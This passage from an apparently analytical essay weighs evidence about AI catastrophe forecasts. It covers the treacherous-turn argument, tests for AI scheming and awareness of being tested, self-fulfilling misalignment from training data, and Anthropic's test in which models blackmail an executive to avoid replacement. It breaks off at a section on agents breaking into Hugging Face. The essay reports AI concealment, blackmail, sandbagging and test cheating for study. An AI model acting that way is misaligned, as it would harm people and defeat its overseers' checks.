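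The UK institute also tests models on its own set of hacking tasks, and it found rapid progress there too. A mistake in METR's tasks would not affect those results, although they cover only one skill. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. This forecast would not be further confirmation, because the author cites METR's graph as part of the reason for it.

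The doubling time measures capability, which is only one input to a forecast of catastrophe. A system that can finish a month's programming without help might be safe or dangerous. The forecaster also needs to know whether such systems would pursue harmful aims, whether people could stop them, and whether the damage would be permanent. Even when told to assume rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe, as the panel defined it, by 2100.

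### Shared evidence can still be good evidence

None of this makes the estimates circular, because METR times people and models on tasks, and that procedure doesn't assume that AI will cause a disaster. If the measurements are sound, everyone who studies them should reach similar conclusions about the trend, and the measurements deserve to be counted once, at full weight. Discarding them because three organisations had cited them would be a worse mistake than counting them three times.

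Deferring can also be sensible, since someone without time to study AI will usually do better by following a well-informed person than by guessing. If nineteen people follow one good forecaster, each of them probably has a more accurate estimate than before, but the twenty estimates together provide no more evidence than the forecaster's alone. An outsider judging their reliability should therefore look at the forecaster's reasons and ignore the nineteen. Choosing whom to follow on this subject is also hard, because the estimates of specialists and proven forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament differed by roughly a factor of ten.

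Sometimes people have to defer to others because the evidence is secret. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR reported that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Mother Jones calls the report the most influential new evidence in the debate, and notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Until that evidence is available, all the forecasters who raise their estimates because of the report will be relying on the judgement of the same four people.

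Some experts change their minds for reasons of their own. Mother Jones reports that some formerly sceptical observers have partly come round. Their change of view counts for more than another warning from someone who was always worried, provided that they looked at the evidence and weren't just following the crowd. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", which implies that he had previously moved his forecast to a later date. He has apparently revised it in both directions, which suggests that he is at least responding to something.

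Forecasters' written reasons are often more useful than their numbers because other people can check them. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. Historians of nuclear power, aviation and medicine have evidence about how governments respond to early accidents, which they gathered without asking anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

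## When an AI's good and bad behaviour both count as proof of danger

Many people are reassured that chatbots are mostly helpful and obedient. Some of the most worried specialists reply that a dangerous system would behave just as well. They think a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might cooperate for as long as people could still switch it off. They could be right, but anyone who believes this can easily start to count everything an AI does as evidence that it is dangerous.

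### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of the argument appears in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause occasional accidents, but fewer as they get smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a far more general system and test it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the outside world. It behaves better as its intelligence grows, so they release it, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn", in which the AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.

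Bostrom's reasoning relies on instrumental convergence. An AI with bad aims that must stay switched on to achieve them has good reason to cooperate while people are in charge. A friendly AI would cooperate too, so people can't use the sandbox test to distinguish them. The argument isn't circular, because Bostrom doesn't infer the bad aims from the good behaviour.

Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares the argument to one in the philosophy of religion. Atheists argue that some suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and a good God would not allow it. Sceptical theists answer that humans know too little to judge whether suffering that seems pointless really is. The treacherous turn similarly blocks the inference that an AI is benevolent because it seems so. Danaher is sympathetic to Bostrom's view but is unsure whether any amount of testing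 would satisfy Bostrom.

If friendly and treacherous systems are equally likely to pass a test, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, and forecasters should keep whatever estimate they had before. In the circular version of the argument, however, a pass counts as evidence of danger. Bad behaviour is taken to show that the AI is misaligned, and good behaviour is taken to show that it is hiding its misalignment. Only someone who already believed that the AI was misaligned would accept that its good behaviour was an act.

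### Why both outcomes can't raise the probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the same pattern in witch trials. Yudkowsky, now one of the most prominent people warning of AI catastrophe, took the example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about the trials in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof of a woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches were thought to pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison also counted as proof. Spee noticed this because he had dealt with many of the accused, while someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one half of each argument.

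The rule that such trials break follows from the basic laws of probability. Let *M* stand for "the AI is misaligned", *B* for "observers see bad behaviour" and *G* for "observers see only good behaviour". Either *B* or *G* must happen, so

P(*M*) = P(*M* and *B*) + P(*M* and *G*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(*M* | *B*) for the probability of *M* given *B*, this becomes

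P(*M*) = P(*B*) × P(*M* | *B*) + P(*G*) × P(*M* | *G*)

The prior probability of misalignment is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. An average can't be lower than both, so if bad behaviour would raise the probability, good behaviour must lower it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new system is misaligned and a 20% chance that testers will see it behave badly, which would raise the 30% to 50%. Then

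0.30 = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × P(*M* | *G*)

so P(*M* | *G*) is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. The same numbers are easier to follow as a count of 100 systems.

| | Behave badly | Behave well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Not misaligned | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Ten systems behave badly without being misaligned, perhaps because of a bug or an ambiguous instruction. Of the 80 that behave well, 20 (25%) are misaligned.

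Good behaviour lowers the estimate by only 5 points, while bad behaviour would raise it by 20. This is consistent because good behaviour is four times as likely. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. If misaligned systems hide bad behaviour well, testers will rarely see it, and good behaviour will barely lower the estimate. The next table keeps the 30% prior and the rise to 50%, and changes only the chance of seeing bad behaviour.

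| Chance of seeing bad behaviour | Probability of misalignment after good behaviour |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 27.8% |
| 2% | 29.6% |
| 0.2% | 29.96% |

So a forecaster who expects concealment can reasonably say that good behaviour is hardly reassuring. But the last column would stay below 30% however many rows were added to the table. Good behaviour is evidence of danger only if misaligned systems are so careful that they misbehave less often than harmless ones. In that case, misbehaviour would be evidence of safety, and few people who worry about AI treat it that way.

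The mistake is tempting because good behaviour can raise the probability that a system is hiding misalignment, even as it lowers the probability that the system is misaligned at all. Suppose that 30 of 100 systems are misaligned, and that half of those always hide it while the other half eventually misbehave. Suppose also that the 70 harmless systems always behave well. After long testing, 15 systems have misbehaved and 85 remain, of which 15 are misaligned. For any one of the 85, the probability of *concealed* misalignment has risen from 15% to about 18%, but the probability of any misalignment has fallen from 30% to the same 18%. More tests of this kind can't lower the figure further, because the 15 remaining misaligned systems would pass them all.

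### Team B and the missing submarine detector

American intelligence had a similar problem with the Soviet Union. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B wrote an assessment of Soviet forces to challenge the official estimates. One official estimate was that the Soviets had little chance of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B objected that the Soviets had been working hard since the mid-1960s on ways to detect submarines without using sound, for example from magnetic effects or wakes.

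Nobody had found a working Soviet non-acoustic system. Team B wrote, in text the CIA later declassified, that given the Soviet effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It said the implication "could be that the Soviets have, in fact ...".

The absence of a system is hard to understand only if the research should have succeeded by then, and the problem may have been too difficult. Team B was right to count heavy spending as some reason to expect a system, but failing to find one can't be a further reason. Suppose, as an invented example, that the spending justified a 40% probability that a system existed, and that American intelligence had a 50% chance of spotting one if it did. Finding nothing would then lower the probability to 25%. If the Americans had no chance of spotting it, the probability would stay at 40%.

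Team B did hedge. It wrote "could be", admitted that nobody could forecast Soviet success with any assurance, and asked for a review by neutral scientists. It insisted only that the chance of success was above zero, which is hard to dispute.

Team B's rule for interpreting Soviet statements was worse. It held that Communist leaders had to mean what they told their own people, because otherwise they would confuse their officials. Anything different they told Westerners in private "can be assumed to have the purpose of influencing foreign public opinion". Under this rule, Team B would treat an aggressive speech as evidence of aggressive aims and a conciliatory remark as evidence of deceit.

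Other parts of the report used better evidence. Someone who had examined the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported that it was twice the American estimate, and this evidence didn't depend on any theory of Soviet motives. Team B also forecast that the Soviets might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, a number analysts could later check.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing errors such as mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. But the Senate Intelligence Committee published the criticism that the panel on Soviet objectives reflected only one segment of opinion. Even if the panel was right about mirror-imaging, it could have judged its own assumptions poorly, because its members had little reason to challenge them.

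### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods would give a superhuman AI alien preferences, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute.

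They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about today's systems, not for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists, which they agree would be unreasonable to demand. They can't find such a theory in the book. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues quote the book's answer that a chatbot's friendliness is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. They object that anyone could dismiss a person's behaviour in the same way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

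The passage about friendliness isn't circular. "Not very much evidence" fits the lower rows of the table above, where good behaviour slightly reduces the probability. The reason for discounting friendliness also doesn't depend on the forecast, because developers train chatbots to be friendly whether or not AI is dangerous. A closer comparison would be an office that fires anyone who doesn't bring cookies. Bringing cookies would then be little evidence of generosity, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the cookies were poisoned.

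The poisoning idea is absurd because its prior probability is so low. People have long experience of colleagues, and hardly any are murderers. Nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI, so the two sides have to argue about the prior on other grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could easily have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can only change the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child in a culture, which usually instils that culture's values. Further friendly conversations with chatbots won't do much to settle this disagreement.

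Conservation of expected evidence is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares when they cite bad behaviour. Their online appendix lists six examples, including blackmail by one model, cheating on coding tasks by another, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts. If so, a new model that did none of these things would have to count against the theory, at least a little. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares always explain the data afterwards and never commit to predictions in advance. To the extent that this is true, it is the most damaging part of the charge.

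But Barnett and colleagues make the same mistake in the other direction. They call all six behaviours "distinctly human" and therefore no evidence of alien drives. They also set aside models' strange responses to adversarial prompts because a superintelligent AI might never face such prompts. Models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done. If that resemblance is enough to rule out alien drives, almost no misbehaviour could be evidence for them. S.K., a reader who answered the essay line by line, offers as a possible exception a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit.

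The label may not matter much. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because people want different things.

### Hard to test and still true

S.K. has a better reply to the point about plotting. No existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with bad aims would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, misaligned and harmless models would both refrain from plotting, and the absence of plots has a likelihood ratio close to 1, though not exactly 1, because a weak system with bad aims might misjudge its chances and try anyway.

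Another reader on the forum argued that some arguments about AI are logical and don't depend on observation. If a person can work out how an AI might behave well during training to keep its aims, a more capable AI could work it out too. This argument shows that concealment is possible, but not how probable it is.

A claim can be hard to test and still be true. Suppose a reservoir has never been more than half full, and an engineer says that the dam will break when the water reaches the top. Decades of safe operation at half full barely test her claim. The difficulty of testing it isn't evidence for or against her, because the claim would be equally hard to test if she were wrong. The council should judge the claim by her reasons for it, such as her calculation of the wall's strength, which it can check without filling the reservoir.

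For AI, these other reasons often get too little scrutiny. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that the papers describe futures that can be neither proved nor disproved. Many authors simply assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware. Almost none discussed what this AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres and investment. Bareis and colleagues recommend examining these assumptions and focusing less on the worst imaginable outcome.

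That is good advice for anyone assessing the treacherous turn. The argument doesn't require consciousness, but it assumes that an AI has lasting aims, can plan, and can tell when people are able to stop it. Bareis and colleagues go too far when they describe the danger as a "wishful worry" rather than a plausible future, because an assumption that nobody has defended may still be correct. They also searched only two databases of academic journals, in September 2024, so they missed later experiments and much work published elsewhere.

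Sceptics can also misuse missing evidence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) argues that people should be more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe because sixty years have passed without an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. That does justify more scepticism, but only the last few years count for much. For most of the sixty years, no machine came close to being able to redesign itself, so nobody would have expected an explosion even if the theory were true. El Louadi also wrote before events such as the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

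He also treats false statements, bias and flattery by AI models as ordinary engineering problems, which they may well be. But if a sceptic puts every failure in that category and then cites the lack of any other kind as proof that AI is safe, the argument is as circular as the one about hidden misalignment.

### Looking for concealment directly

Concealment requires abilities that researchers can look for separately. A system that behaves well only while people are watching has to be able to tell when they are, and it has to behave worse when it thinks they aren't.

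In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against such behaviour, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

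Anthropic tried to get round this problem in the safety report it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that month. Researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to represent a suspicion that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then behaved worse.

Recognising a test is weak evidence of bad aims by itself, because many test scenarios are contrived and a harmless model could notice that too. A difference in behaviour is more informative, but it also has other possible explanations. Suppressing part of a model's activity might impair its judgement, which researchers can check by suppressing unrelated patterns to the same degree. A model might also be imitating the deceptive AIs in the stories it was trained on.

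Even an imperfect test that the system doesn't suspect is a test can be far more informative than another friendly conversation. Suppose that a system has behaved well, leaving a 25% chance that it is misaligned, and that 80% of misaligned systems would behave worse when they didn't suspect a test, compared with 10% of harmless ones. With these invented figures, worse behaviour would raise the chance of misalignment to about 73%, and no change for the worse would lower it to about 7%.

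| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test | 8 | 73% |
| Behaves equally well | 0.22 | 7% |

Both results change the estimate a lot, but in opposite directions, so someone who would raise it after the first result has to lower it after the second.

The strongest evidence against concealment would be a model that behaves as well as it does in tests even in situations it takes to be real and unobserved, where it could gain something by misbehaving. Researchers would also have to show that their methods can find concealment when it exists, which they could do by training a model to hide an aim and asking a separate team to discover it. The evidence would be stronger if newer models got better at recognising tests and still behaved no worse outside them, since recognising tests makes concealment easier.

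A sufficiently intelligent system might recognise the tests and behave well just to pass them. Bostrom suggests that it might even malfunction in a reassuring way and let its developers shut it down, if it expected them to build a successor with similar aims. A future system may be able to do that, in which case the tests would reveal little about it. But a forecaster who takes this view can't use the tests as evidence in either direction, because it would be inconsistent to dismiss a good result as a trick and then cite a bad result from the same test as confirmation of danger.

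These tests would also miss another danger Bostrom describes, in which the AI has nothing to hide at first. An AI that aims to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. To find this kind of problem in advance, researchers would have to give the system new powers in a simulation and see what it does with them.

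## AI systems that learn from forecasts of AI catastrophe

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories and forecasts about AI deceiving people and seizing power. If a model misbehaves in a test because it learned from those forecasts how an AI is supposed to act, the forecasts partly caused its behaviour, so that behaviour isn't fully independent evidence for them. Such misbehaviour otherwise seems to be clearer evidence of danger than good behaviour from a model that might be hiding something.

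### From forecast to test result

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. During post-training, developers shape it into a helpful assistant. A model that has only been pretrained will continue whatever text it is given. If that text is the opening of a story about an AI facing shutdown, the model will have the AI act as AIs usually do in such stories.

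A forecast could therefore help to create the evidence for itself:

1. People write that advanced AI will lie, resist shutdown and take power.
2. Developers include this writing in the pretraining text.
3. The model learns to predict that an AI under threat will behave this way.
4. Post-training casts the model as an AI assistant, without fully replacing what it learned about AIs.
5. Researchers test the assistant in a scenario where someone is about to shut it down, and it lies or makes threats.
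6. Writers cite the test as confirming the forecast, and their articles become training text for later models.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models' bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies at small scale, and only then ask a company to try them at large scale. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he has also called the effect "pretty hypothetical".

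Nobody disputes that developers train models on writing about AI catastrophe, or that people cite tests of those models as evidence. Researchers disagree about how much the writing changes a model's behaviour, particularly after post-training.

### Changing the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models that differed mainly in what they learned about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was far smaller than the leading chatbots. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most documents that discussed AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents,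 about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly (for the third) or well (for the fourth) when the stakes were high.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Another AI model had written the scenarios from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. One scenario was based on *AI 2027*, in which an AI tries to make its successor loyal to itself. In that scenario, the model is in charge of designing its own successor and must choose whose values to build in.

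| Text about AI in training | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The third row is the most direct test of Turner's hypothesis, and its result is weak. The researchers based the extra documents on the article questions, with nearly 2,800 documents of each kind per question, but misaligned answers to those questions rose by only 6 points, from 45% to 51%. On the textbook questions, which the documents were not based on, misaligned answers didn't rise at all. A model that guessed at random would give misaligned answers about 50% of the time, so neither 45% nor 51% indicates a strong preference for misbehaving.

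Removing text about AI made a bigger difference on both sets of questions. This is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed positive and neutral discussion along with the gloomy forecasts, and the resulting model knew little about AI of any kind. Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and small differences between the models could be due to chance.

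They then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on additional good examples. The model trained on additional bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has already learned to represent it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of training, some of the harm remained after post-training.

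### Larger models and other kinds of text

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini, which is much more capable than Tice's models. Researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then got the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have masked a difference.

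On Tice's questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. On more realistic tests, the pattern mostly disappeared. The copy that had learned from bad examples did about as well as the one with good examples on most tests of conversation, and better on one. The copy with good examples did better on a blackmail scenario. When the copies acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

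This null result is useful, but it covers only the effect of *adding* documents. All three copies had already learned from the internet's usual discussion of AI during pretraining, so the comparison can't show how that discussion affected them. OpenAI also says it may have used too few documents or added them too late.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about a tenth of the documents its models learned from. A 3-billion-parameter model made safer choices in dilemmas about AI if it saw the comments throughout pretraining, but not if it saw them only at the end. Tice and colleagues had obtained most of their benefit from late additions. The two results therefore suggest different conclusions about timing, although comments that express values are a different treatment from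 stories about AIs. Neither experiment shows how much the forecasts already on the internet affect models.

Text may not need to be about AI to teach a model harmful behavior. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%. The model also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant. A model could therefore learn blackmail from thrillers about human blackmailers, even if every forecast of AI catastrophe were deleted from its training data.

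Extra training on a finished model has more influence than the same stories scattered through billions of pages. AI Futures Project's *Against misalignment as self fulfilling* makes this objection to a similar experiment, in which documents made a model more likely to cheat on tasks. It adds that even simple post-training removed most of the tendency. The group accepts that the effect can occur but doubts that it causes much behaviour in practice. It has an interest in the answer because it published *AI 2027*, but anyone can check its objections against the experiments.

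### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known result that might have come from such a loop. Researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. In the main scenario, the model has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is changing direction, that an executive called Kyle will replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4o in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

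The researchers also removed parts of the scenario to see what was causing the behaviour.

| Situation | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, and a conflict over goals | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| Replacement only | 86% | 66% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the models didn't blackmail people merely because they could. But the high rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in real use. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They had also closed off the alternatives by hinting that talking to Kyle would fail and that his superiors were out of reach. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

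People who expect AI to seek power can point out that the blackmail appeared when the model had something to lose. Instrumental convergence predicts this, but so does imitation. The scenario has the plot of a thriller, with an AI minutes from shutdown, a guilty secret in the inbox and a chief executive stuck on a plane. Without the threat, it no longer has that plot, so a model imitating thrillers would also be less likely to resort to blackmail.

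In another part of the experiment, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Imitation could explain this difference, even though one might expect a model that was only acting to misbehave at least as much when it thought nothing was real. The AIs in stories take their situation to be real, so a model imitating one could write that this was no test and then carry on with the story. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

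### What Anthropic now says about the cause

Euronews (May 2026) quoted Anthropic as believing that the original source of Claude's blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The company's more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considers three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that other training had produced it as a side effect, or that safety training had left a gap and the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining. It favours the third, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with access to email.

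In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have been tied partly to the Claude character rather than to AIs in general. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that a scaled-down version of the old post-training barely lowered a smaller model's misalignment rate. Training models on fiction about AIs that behave well reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In one experiment, training on a larger set of stories and documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

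Together these results make it fairly likely that the tendency came from pretraining and that safety training failed to correct it. They are much weaker evidence that writing about evil AI, rather than something else in pretraining, was responsible. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction, but they report no experiment in which they removed it. Stories about good AIs could reduce misbehaviour whatever its cause. A small set of chats in which the AI advised *users* on their ethical dilemmas worked even better, bringing misbehaviour close to zero. That result is little reason to think that Claude blackmailed Kyle because it had too little practice giving advice.

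Tice's group complains in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that Anthropic did not describe its research in enough detail for anyone to replicate it. A more direct experiment would filter the pretraining text as Tice and colleagues did, but for a model capable enough to take the blackmail test. A second version could remove human blackmailers from the text and keep the AI villains, to separate the effect of forecasts from that of crime fiction.

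### Weaker evidence and the same harm

The blackmail test is relevant to two questions that people often confuse. One is whether goal-directed systems tend to seek power regardless of what they have learned from human writing. The other is whether a particular model would do something harmful in a situation like the one in the test.

Imitation matters a great deal to the first question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the general theory a 20% chance of being true. Blackmail in the test is 90% likely if the theory is true, and 10% likely if it is false and models learn nothing from stories. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and seeing blackmail raises the theory's probability to 69%. But if models do learn from stories, blackmail might be 60% likely even if the theory is false. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and seeing blackmail raises the probability only to 27%. The test still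 supports the theory a little, and other arguments for it are unaffected.

The origin of the behaviour hardly matters for the second question. As The Next Web (2026) points out, the message in Kyle's inbox harms him equally whether it came from a wish to survive or from a pattern that imitates one. A model that could act out an AI takeover well enough to succeed would be as dangerous as one that wanted power for its own reasons. A self-fulfilling forecast can also be accurate. If AI systems seized power because they had learned that AI systems seize power, the people who predicted it would have been right about the outcome, though possibly wrong about the reason.

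The cause of the behaviour affects what developers should do. If the cause is imitation, better examples may fix the behaviour. If the behaviour follows from pursuing almost any goal, it may come back as models become more capable. The evidence so far partly fits both explanations. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models they had trained on scenarios much like the test, still misbehaved more often than later models in less familiar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models failed in new ways, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

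None of this is a good reason to stop writing about the danger from AI. In Tice's experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well to the training data worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and developers can add them without asking anyone to keep quiet.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast of disaster can also be self-defeating, when it leads people to take precautions that prevent the disaster and the warning then looks false. Suppose a dam has a 60% chance of failing if the council leaves it alone and a 5% chance if the council repairs it, and the council will pay for repairs only if an engineer forecasts at least a 30% chance of failure. No forecast she publishes can be correct, because any figure of 30% or more leads to repairs that reduce the chance to 5%, while any lower figure leaves it at 60%.

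*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts when a prediction could lead people to prevent the catastrophe. An engineer can tell a council that the risk is 60% without repairs and 5% with them, and both figures stay correct whatever the council does. The essay suggests that some disagreement about AI arises from unstated assumptions, with one person assuming strict regulation and another assuming none. It also observes that experts may avoid forecasts that allow for precautions because they fear people will then relax and not take them.

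A reader of the essay objected that the problem is less paradoxical when people respond gradually. If the risk started at 60% and every 10 points in the published forecast prompted enough repair work to reduce it by 5 points, the engineer could publish 40% and be right, because the repairs would lower the risk by 20 points, to 40%. This works only if she knows how the council will react.

Conditional forecasts are clearer, but they don't settle the argument, because once the council has repaired the dam, nobody finds out whether the 60% forecast was right.

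### The Year 2000 problem

The most familiar dispute of this kind is about the Year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, finding and repairing the affected systems. When the date came, there were few serious failures. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others concluded that there had been no real danger.

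The quiet New Year is only weak evidence about whether the computer repairs were necessary. Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that unrepaired computers would have failed badly. After extensive repairs, a quiet night might be 90% likely if the danger had been real and nearly certain if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.9, which lowers the 50% only to about 47%. People who believed in the danger can't cite the quiet as proof that the repairs were necessary, because it was slightly more likely if they weren't.

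Computers that nobody had repaired give much better evidence. If a real danger had a 90% chance of causing a serious failure among them, finding none would lower the probability that the danger was real from 50% to about 9%. Sceptics therefore had a good point that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and had little more trouble. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because those countries relied less on old computer systems and some of their software came from suppliers who had already repaired it.

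Some faults slipped through. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000 until staff noticed in May, and 154 women received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. This shows that the fault could do harm, but it doesn't show that power grids or banks would have collapsed without repairs.

For repaired systems, the best evidence comes from tests run before the deadline. Engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and see whether it stopped working or merely printed the wrong date on a letter. The result doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. A full set of test records would probably show that some repairs prevented serious failures and others were a waste of money.

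AI developers can show that older models resorted to blackmail and that something changed this behaviour, because those models still exist and researchers can run them alongside newer ones. If decades pass without an AI catastrophe, the people who warned of one and the people who dismissed the warnings will both claim to have been right. To judge between them, historians will need records of which dangerous behaviours developers found before release, what happened when developers left a model uncorrected, and how close any real incident came to getting out of control.

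## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in as evidence for AI takeover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) Unlike Anthropic's blackmail test, in which the firm and victim were invented, this attack hit a real company, and OpenAI hadn't planned it. Some people took it as evidence that AI systems may one day permanently take control from humans.

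### What the agents did

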